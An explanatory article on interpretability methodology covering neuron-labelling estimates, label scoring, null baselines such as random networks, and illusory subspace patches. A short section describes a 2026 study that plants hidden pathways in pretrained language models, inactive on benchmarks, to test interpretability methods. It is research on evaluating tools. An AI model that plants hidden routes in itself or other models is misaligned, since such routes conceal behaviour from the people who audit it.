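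Other images support Cammarata's view that the neuron responds to a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. The Hindustan Times adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

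The revision matters because "it detects V shapes" and "it detects cats and cars, which have V shapes in common" lead to different expectations. Four kinds of image show which observations could tell the accounts apart:

| Image | If the neuron detects cats and cars | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A cat's pointed face | Active | Active |
| The corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active |
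| A cat curled into a ball | Active | Inactive |
| A snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive |

The original top examples belong in the top row, where both accounts fit. The pool table is evidence against "cats and cars" as a complete description. The snail's shell fits both accounts, so it doesn't help choose between them. The curled-up cat would be the most informative image for the revised claim, since a strong response to it would mean the neuron detects something about cats besides their outline. The cat legs in the 2020 description also need an explanation. To measure recall, someone would have to collect a range of V shapes, including ordinary ones such as road markings and shirt collars, and count how many leave the neuron inactive.

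Cammarata gives other cases in which seemingly unrelated examples had something in common. One neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr" in them. The Titanic neuron also activated in some apparently unrelated passages where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

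These are good reasons to distrust a quick verdict that a neuron is incoherent, but a determined labeller can find a common element in almost any list. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. The connection is that Italy produces all of them. If that is right, Italian tractors should activate the neuron and German sports cars should not. Until somebody tests inputs like these, the Italian label is a guess. Its fit with every item on the list is weak evidence, because the labeller wrote it to fit them.

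### From 2 per cent to 90 per cent

Cammarata's essay attracted attention mainly for its estimates of how many neurons are interpretable. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL were interpretable. He now puts the figure at about 70 per cent for a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, according to the Hindustan Times. His essay gives a preliminary estimate of about 90 per cent for a newer model, Qwen3-32B.

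| Result | Model | What the researchers counted | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4's short explanation captures more than half the variance in the neuron's activations |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

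The requirement behind the 1.7 per cent figure comes from *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which gives the count as 5,203 neurons. It tests the explanation as much as the neuron. A neuron with a single meaning would fail if GPT-4 described that meaning badly, or described it well but could not account for how strongly the neuron responds to different examples. A neuron with two unrelated meanings could pass if the explanation named both. Mowshowitz therefore warns against reading the figures as an "apples-to-apples" jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent. The 1.7 and 70 per cent results are both for GPT-2 XL, but the rise between them still combines better tools with a different requirement.

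The 90 per cent is also a share of poles, not neurons. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In models like Qwen3-32B, a neuron can activate strongly in either direction, and the two directions may go with different kinds of text. If every neuron has two poles and 10 per cent of poles lack a single main job, then between 10 and 20 per cent of neurons have at least one such pole. The remaining 80 to 90 per cent have one main job at each end, though the two jobs may differ.

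Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty in these figures. The 1.7 per cent figure covers every neuron in the model, so it has no sampling error. The newer GPT-2 XL result is 350 of 500 sampled neurons, or 70 per cent. Its standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 2 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 66 to 74 per cent. For the whole model, that is roughly 203,000 to 227,000 neurons.

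The interval treats each of the 500 verdicts as fixed. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and sees the three as branches of one meaning. A stricter judge could reasonably count "iy" and "do it yourself" as two meanings. In the next table, only the middle row uses the reported share. The other rows use invented counts to show how a different judging rule could change the result.

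| Rule | Neurons with "one meaning" | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related offshoots count as separate meanings | 290 | 58% | 54–62% |
| Related offshoots count as part of the main meaning | 350 | 70% | 66–74% |
| Two related jobs also count as one meaning | 425 | 85% | 82–88% |

None of the intervals overlap. Using 50,000 neurons instead of 500 would shrink the middle interval to about 0.4 points either side of 70, but the three judges would disagree just as much.

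In the published figures for Qwen3-32B, 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are "not yet understood". Counting two related jobs as one meaning would raise the first figure to about 97 per cent. Cammarata writes that the share depends on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what one regards as "one thing", and that he doesn't consider a single score very important. He kept the number because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

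### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He objects that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The two researchers could therefore disagree about whether a neuron has a single meaning even if they agreed on all its activations.

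Cammarata replies, in effect, that the question to argue about is why several meanings share a neuron, not how many there are. He thinks two or three meanings found in the same neuron belong together, because the network groups things that are similar for its purposes. If the grouping follows from how the neuron developed during training, researchers can hope to work it out, but if it is arbitrary, knowing one meaning doesn't help with the next.

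The claim that a neuron's meanings are related is substantive, but the percentage of neurons with "one main job" is a poor test of it. A better test would be to tell someone a neuron's main meaning and have them pick out its other meanings from a list that includes decoys. If the meanings are related, the person should do clearly better than chance.

Another way to decide which activations belong together is to look at how the neuron affects the rest of the network. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later ones use it, then group the activations by these connections. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found a neuron that promotes the word "John" on two very different prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel.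 The neuron has two unrelated meanings, password cracking and the Bible, if judged by its inputs, but only one if judged by its output. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This seems to support Cammarata, but they counted occasions on which a neuron was active and looked only for two concepts on the same occasion, so their figure doesn't measure the same thing as his 90 per cent.

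Nanda also worries, the Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for something else. Better labels for individual neurons would not solve this problem, because the danger would come from the combination. This objection is stronger against treating labels as a safety guarantee than against using them as a starting point for experiments, which is closer to what Cammarata proposes.

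### How researchers score automated labels

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so language models now write most descriptions and other language models often test them. Tigges and colleagues use research agents, which run experiments on a neuron before they describe it. They report three main results for the descriptions:

| Test | What the language model does with the description | Result |
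|---|---|---|
| Detection | Judges whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token, in the strong range | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Synthesis | Writes new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Detection against random text is fairly easy, because most random passages have nothing to do with the label. For the Titanic neuron, the description "ships" might score almost as well as "the Titanic", since few random passages mention ships. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about the Lusitania or modern cruise liners.

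A judge with 95 per cent accuracy can also raise many false alarms when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate the neuron and the judge finds 95 of them. The judge also wrongly picks 4,995 of the other 99,900. Fewer than 2 per cent of the passages picked would actually activate the neuron. The description may still be good, but 95 per cent accuracy doesn't mean that the description can be used to find the neuron's activations in ordinary text.

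Simulation is more demanding because it requires the right activation strength at the right token, and it measures the effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues score it by comparing the damage from ablating the neuron with the damage that remains when simulated activations replace the real ones. The 73 per cent applies to strong activations and is a share of the damage that could be restored, which they treat as a ceiling. If the ceiling for some neuron were 80 per cent of the total damage, a description that recovered 73 per cent of it would recover about 58 per cent of the total (0.73 × 80).

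Synthesis has the opposite weakness to detection: it can pass a description that is too narrow. A model told only about Colorado could write text that activates the Colorado neuron very strongly, without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. Using both tests helps, because a description that is too broad should produce text that activates the neuron less strongly in synthesis, and one that is too narrow should miss passages in detection. Even then, a mode missing from the description may be so rare that it barely affects either score. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

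### What a label should carry

A short name is convenient in a diagram, but it should lead to a record that lets readers check it. For the invented Titanic neuron, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The Titanic; at weaker activations, other voyages and steam-age technology |
| Dataset | 10,000 excerpts drawn at random from a named corpus |
| Examples | Five chosen at random from each part of the range: above 80% of the maximum, 50–80%, and below 50% |
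| Failures | 120 activating excerpts not about the Titanic; 20 about the Titanic that leave the neuron inactive |
| Score | Precision 40% and recall 80% over all activations; 100% and 20% above 80% of the maximum |
| Scoring rule | Who or what judged the excerpts, what counted as a match, and which inactive texts served as comparisons |

Choosing examples at random within each part of the range matters, because a labeller who picks them will tend to pick those that fit the label. The two kinds of failure need separate searches. Reading down the list of activations reveals activating excerpts that don't fit the label, but finding the 20 inactive excerpts requires searching the dataset for the Titanic. If the neuron's effect on the output is known, as with "John", that belongs in the record too.

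Cammarata is wary of standardising such things across all neurons, and his example of percentiles shows why. Some researchers define a strong activation by its rank and others by its size relative to the maximum. For the Titanic neuron, the strongest tenth of the activations and those above 80 per cent of the maximum are the same 20 excerpts. If a neuron's 200 activations were spread evenly from zero to the maximum, the first definition would select 20 and the second 40. A fixed format can still accommodate this if it lets researchers choose the cut-off and has them report it with the number of examples on each side.

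## Convincing explanations of random networks

One way to check an interpretability method is to run it where there should be nothing to find, such as on a network with random weights. The result is a null baseline, and the best-known example comes from neuroscience. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. They then tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

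A voxel with no real response had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, so about eight of the 8,064 should pass by luck. Sixteen is not very surprising, because the standard processing smooths the image, which tends to produce false positives in groups of neighbours. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a much more lenient threshold.

Many neuroscientists skipped this correction at the time. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had made it. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about corrections.

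### Ten thousand tests

Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they search a large set of features for one that matches a concept. Suppose they test 10,000 features at the 5 per cent level and none is related to the concept. On average, 500 will still pass. If 200 features do track the concept and the test detects 80 per cent of them, the researchers will get, on average, 160 true findings and 490 false ones (5 per cent of the other 9,800), so about three quarters of their list will be wrong.

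The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5 per cent at most, but it also misses more real effects. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results accepted. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank × 0.05 / 10,000, and accepts that result and all those before it. For example, it compares the 100th smallest p-value with 0.0005.

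A related error is to pick the best feature and report its score on the same data. Suppose an autoencoder has 73,728 features, as in one study below, and every feature is independent noise. Over 100 labelled texts, the best feature would still have a correlation of about 0.4 with the label. If the researcher chose the feature on one set of texts and scored it on another, the correlation would fall to around zero.

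### Sentiment in a random BERT

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, looked for signs of sentiment in BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence's tokens. Several principal components (the main directions in which the activations vary) correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

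Correcting for multiple tests might remove some of the correlations, but it probably wouldn't explain the probe's result. A random network converts every "terrible" to the same initial random vector, and every "wonderful" to a different one. The average over a sentence therefore keeps some information about which words the sentence contains, and the probe can learn which patterns go with good reviews. Unlike the dead salmon, which had no information about the photographs, the random network has information about the text, although it has learned nothing about sentiment.

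Beating chance is therefore weak evidence that a trained network has learned something. Méloux and colleagues compare it with random versions of itself instead, using this p-value:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

They tried this with 1,000 sentences and 20 random networks. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probe identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers were distinguishable, but their advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over a simple baseline.

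The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5 per cent level only if it beats all 20. The later layers also showed a growing advantage over the random networks. A Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons across BERT's 12 layers would lower the threshold to 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042, which no layer could reach with fewer than 239 random networks.

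Méloux and colleagues call removing such false findings "a very low bar for interpretability". They think many of the field's failures arise because several incompatible explanations often fit the same measurements. They want researchers to treat every explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they are considering and how they will measure error. They would then test the explanation against meaningful alternatives and report the uncertainty. A random network is only one alternative, and not always the most interesting. For sentiment, a more serious alternative might be that BERT just counts positive and negative words.

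### Saliency maps that survive randomisation

The first widely known test of this kind in machine learning examined saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influence an image classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of a trained Inception v3 network block by block, from the output to the input. They made new maps at each of the 17 stages and compared them with the originals.

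| Method | How it scores a pixel or region | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change to the pixel changes the answer's score | The map changes |
| GradCAM | How much the last convolutional layer's response in that region supports the answer | The map changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | A gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value | The object stays visible, but the signs become unrelated to the original ones |
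| Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | A gradient, with negative values removed at each step back through the network | The map barely changes |

The third row shows why looking at the maps isn't enough. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying them by any gradient gives zero. The map therefore shows the shape of the digit even if the gradients are random. Some of the maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical image tool that uses no trained network.

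In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients changed too, but still highlighted the digit in a way that an analyst could mistake for a real explanation.

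A map that stays the same when the weights change can't show what the network learned. But a map can pass the test and still be wrong. Random noise generated from the weights would pass, because different weights would give different noise.

Whether a method fails the test can also depend on the images. *Sanity Checks* used datasets in which each picture mostly shows one object, so a trained and a random network may both produce maps of that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation's failure on the original test therefore does not show that it ignores the weights on every task.

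### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 entries from each autoencoder. To score each description, the language model judged whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the entry.

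In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word never had the same vector twice. The scores then fell to near chance, so the method does not produce good descriptions for every kind of input.

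The descriptions of the random networks may have been correct. The random networks' entries tended to respond to one token or a few, and a description like "the word 'snake'" is easy to get right. In the trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. The average score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find more in a trained transformer than in a random one.

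### What a random network keeps

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in the text. Suppose the vector for a piece of text is x = 3a + 2b, where a and b are feature directions. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = 3(Wa) + 2(Wb). The directions have changed, but the same two features are present in the same amounts, and an autoencoder could find them. Real networks also have steps that are not simple multiplication. In toy experiments, small random networks with such steps appeared to preserve this structure and sometimes to strengthen it, though Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result. Adebayo and colleagues make a similar point about images, where the architecture alone can produce useful representations before any training.

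A positive result on a random network therefore does not make the trained network's result empty. The trained network may contain the same information and also use it. The baseline affects which claim the result can support:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The activations contain information about sentiment | A probe that beats guessing on new texts |
| Training made sentiment easier to read from the activations | A probe that does better on the trained network than on random copies |
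| The network uses the information | An intervention on it that changes the output |

Suppose a sentiment probe is right 80 per cent of the time on the trained network and 70 per cent on random copies, where guessing would give 50 (these numbers are invented). The first claim then has a margin of 30 points over guessing, and the second a margin of 10 over the random copies. Training may have replaced the random network's information about single words with something quite different that predicts sentiment a little better, so the 10-point margin doesn't show how much of what the probe reads was learned.

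### Random directions in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The version that best matched a normal autoencoder had directions that could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. Its automated descriptions were 88 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent for the normal one. It did equally well at editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

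Directions kept near their random starts could still learn a great deal. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in the main model, Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions.

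When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the autoencoder reconstructed 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent when the directions were learned. Its score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. Those two measures distinguish learned directions from random ones. But both versions were 70 per cent accurate at predicting a concept from the single best entry. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance.

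Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders find features that are known to exist. They built artificial data from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. All four reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best recovered 43 per cent. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

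### Attention maps and word properties

The post-mortem *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, January 2026) describes the same kind of failure in two older methods. The researchers wanted to study how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a dog. They began with attention maps, which show how strongly each position in a text attends to the others. The maps seemed to show linguistic relations, even after the researchers shuffled the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), swapped positions or added noise. By the middle layers, the vector at each position had also become much less similar to the embedding of its original word, so attention between two positions there does not necessarily reflect a relation between the two words.

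The second method predicts properties that people associate with a word, such as "has fur", from the word's embedding. Researchers often take accurate predictions as evidence that the embedding contains this knowledge. Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the analysis with shuffled properties and with random values. They also estimated the best score the method could reach on each dataset by using it to predict the real properties from themselves.

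| Dataset | Real properties | Shuffled properties | Random values | Best possible with real properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as "nearly the same" as the real ones, but the shuffled scores are only 33 to 41 per cent as high. The results show that a substantial score is possible without meaningful properties, so a researcher should compare the real score of 0.25 with the shuffled score of 0.10, not with zero. The results don't show that embeddings lack information about meaning. Abdelhalim and colleagues also replaced each word's category with a random one, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But all the other properties were still correct, so the drop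 could be small simply because categories are a small part of the dataset.

### Choosing a null baseline

Each baseline removes one possible source of a result and keeps the others, so the right choice depends on the claim.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a clearly better real result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture and the inputs | The architecture and inputs are enough to produce the result |
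| Random weights with trained embeddings | The learned word vectors as well | The word vectors are enough |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the number of examples with each label | The method fits any labels equally well |
| Random directions | The trained network | Any direction would do |
| Random circuits of the same size | The trained network and the number of edges | Any circuit that large would do |

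Shuffled labels are a poor test of what training added. The probe on the random BERT would probably pass, because the words in a review correlate with its real label but not with a shuffled one. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights is a better test, but it reveals little about whether a particular circuit in the trained network matters. To test that, a researcher needs to compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, as a pre-registered study described later does.

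How the weights are randomised can also change the result. Heap and colleagues made some of their random networks by drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and others by using the model's weights from before training. On several measures, the networks with matched weights were closer to the trained model, possibly because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who used only the untrained weights could have mistaken some of the effect of weight size for an effect of what the network had learned.

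## When an intervention seems to confirm an explanation

A sentiment probe can succeed even on a random network, so researchers usually want to see an intervention before they accept that a model uses certain information. If changing one direction in the activations changes the output as predicted, many conclude that the direction carries the concept. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this conclusion can be wrong, because the intervention can create a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use.

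### A patch along the diagonal

When researchers patch along a direction, they replace not the whole activation but only its projection, meaning how far it extends in that direction. For a direction v of length 1:

patched activation = original activation + (source projection − original projection) × v

For such a patch to change the output, the two prompts must differ along v, and later parts of the network must respond to v. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One differs between the prompts but is causally disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but barely varies on normal inputs.

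Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 holds the input x, but the output is simply the value of unit 2, which is 0 for every input. The activation is therefore (x, 0). A researcher patches along the diagonal direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2), replacing the activation's component in that direction with the one from an input x'.

1. The projections are x/√2 for the original input and x'/√2 for the source.
2. Their difference is (x' − x)/√2.
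3. Multiplying this by v adds (x' − x)/2 to each unit.
4. The activation becomes ((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2), so the output rises from 0 to (x' − x)/2.

With x = 1 and x' = 5, the possible patches compare as follows.

| What the researcher patches | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0) | 0 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (5, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (3, 2) | 2 |

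The output now depends on the source input, even though nothing carries x to the output in normal operation. The researcher could therefore wrongly report that the diagonal carries it. An automatic search would also find the diagonal, because the shift at an angle a to unit 1 is (x' − x) × cos a × sin a, which is largest at 45 degrees.

Makelov and colleagues use a similar example with a third unit that does carry x. Apart from a minus sign, the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, and this sum normally equals x. Patching the diagonal of units 1 and 2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's output. Patching unit 3 also gives 5, so you can't tell from the outputs alone which of the two directions the network normally uses.

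Feed-forward layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 feed-forward neurons but uses them to add a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the rest of the model.

### Name order in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on the indirect-object task, in which the S-Inhibition Heads signal which name to avoid, partly through that name's position. They used distributed alignment search to find a single direction that carries this position signal. The method adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They trained the direction on two sentence templates, tested it on a third, and patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

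The table gives the average fall in the logit difference and the share of prompts on which the model switched to favouring the wrong name. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the model favours the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Preference switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in feed-forward layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
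| All of feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the feed-forward direction nearly halves the logit difference, although patching the whole layer slightly increases it. This mismatch alone doesn't show that the direction is misleading, because it also occurs in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the direction genuine. Removing the disconnected part of each direction distinguishes the two cases better. The feed-forward direction then keeps 29 per cent of its effect, while the residual-stream direction keeps 91 per cent.

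Other tests support the same reading. The feed-forward layer's output normally hardly reflects the order of the names, but it clearly does after the patch. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones in a side calculation, the search found a direction with an even larger effect. The search therefore succeeded more because of where the layer sits in the network than because of anything the layer had learned. In the residual stream, by contrast, only the S-Inhibition Heads' contributions along the direction changed with the order of the names, which agrees with the published circuit.

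### Changing a fact

Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts that the model recalled correctly. For each pair, they searched for a direction in a feed-forward layer that, when patched, would make the model give one subject the other's answer. These patches very often worked. But the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

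This result also affects claims about where a model stores facts. Some researchers edit a fact by making a small change to a layer's output weights, and take success as a sign that the layer stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues prove that any patch along a direction has a matching weight edit with the same effect on the layer's output at that token. In their experiments, the edits and patches changed the model's predictions almost equally. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which may explain why earlier researchers found that editing worked about as well in such layers as in those that do.

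They expect the problem to be common wherever an unused feed-forward layer lies between two parts that communicate through the residual stream. The layer receives the signal, so its activations will differ between prompts along some direction, and activations along another direction can imitate the signal in the layer's output. Their argument is informal, and they demonstrated the effect in only two settings.

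Makelov and colleagues recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where the signal can't bypass the patch, and looking for evidence beyond the final output. Their experiments suggest checking whether the effect survives without the direction's disconnected part, whether the direction varies on normal inputs, and which earlier parts of the model write to it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They regard the results as discoveries about distributed representations, in which many neurons jointly carry one piece of information. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction may include a disconnected part. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, is an author of both papers.

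To show this, Wu and colleagues apply the test to unit 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching unit 3 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5, but patching with the remainder gives only 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects unit 3.

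This depends on how the test scales the remainder, whose length is only about 0.45. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, the patch gives exactly 5. Wu and colleagues write that the original code did rescale, and they expect this to make the gap larger, but a direct calculation shows that it closes the gap. Rescaling also closes the gap for the misleading diagonal, so both directions pass the test with rescaling and lose most of their effect without it. The toy network has a single output number, so its output can respond to only one direction. It can't show how well the test works in a real feed-forward layer, which has hundreds of such directions.

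The objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues regard switching the preference on 4.2 per cent of prompts as a failure to find anything, because their own studies often reach much higher figures, around 85 per cent in one case. They also point out that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipate part of this. They would not expect a patch to one part at one token to switch the answer often, because several heads write the position signal and several read it.

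For factual recall, the researchers searched for a direction using one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others. A direction that makes the model return one particular answer may reveal little about how the model recalls facts in general. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, so the factual results are weak evidence against a search done with proper training and test sets. The indirect-object result doesn't have this weakness, because its test prompts used new names and a new template.

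The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object search and got similar results, about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feed-forward layer. They conclude that the layer carries hardly any information about name position, and they accept that directions of the disputed kind will be common. The two sides disagree about what a successful patch along such a direction means. Makelov and colleagues hold that an explanation has to describe what the model does on normal inputs, so they consider a patch that activates a dormant pathway misleading. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of real causal structure in the network.

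Both descriptions can be true of the same patch. But the claim that the model uses a direction to track name order is about how the model normally operates, and the patch alone doesn't support it. Failing the test for a disconnected part is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the direction is wrong.

### Planting a hidden route

Later work has replaced the word "illusion" with more specific terms. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an intervened activation divergent if it falls outside the range that normal inputs of the intended class produce. In the two-unit example, every normal activation has the form (x, 0), so (3, 2) is divergent. Some divergence is harmless, but it is a problem for claims about normal operation when it activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive on normal inputs but influences behaviour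 under the intervention.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, because nobody knows all the pathways in a trained model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) avoids this problem by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. These are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave as before. On a task about gender, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes came mainly through planted pathways. The search still succeeded when the researchers excluded the directions that the model actually uses.

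The study also offers a test, which holds later units within the range they have on normal runs with the same output and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. In the two-unit example, holding unit 2 at zero would remove all of the effect. The test separated right from wrong mechanisms with a score of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, provided the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. The 81 to 100 per cent figure applies to models with a deliberately planted pathway, so it doesn't estimate how often published interventions succeed for the wrong reason.

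### Three kinds of causal claim

Even an intervention that acts through the pathway the model normally uses supports only some claims. Joshi and colleagues illustrate their three rungs with a model that refuses harmful requests, and the sentences below adapt their example.

| Evidence | A sentence it permits | A sentence it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Association: a classifier predicts refusal from a layer's activations | "Refusal can be predicted from this layer." | "This layer computes refusal." |
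| Average effect: an edit to the layer changes how often the model refuses | "Across the tested prompts, this edit raised the refusal rate." | "This is the refusal mechanism." |
| Counterfactual: what the edit would have done on one observed run | "On this prompt, the edit would have made the model refuse." | "The edit would stop other attacks too." |

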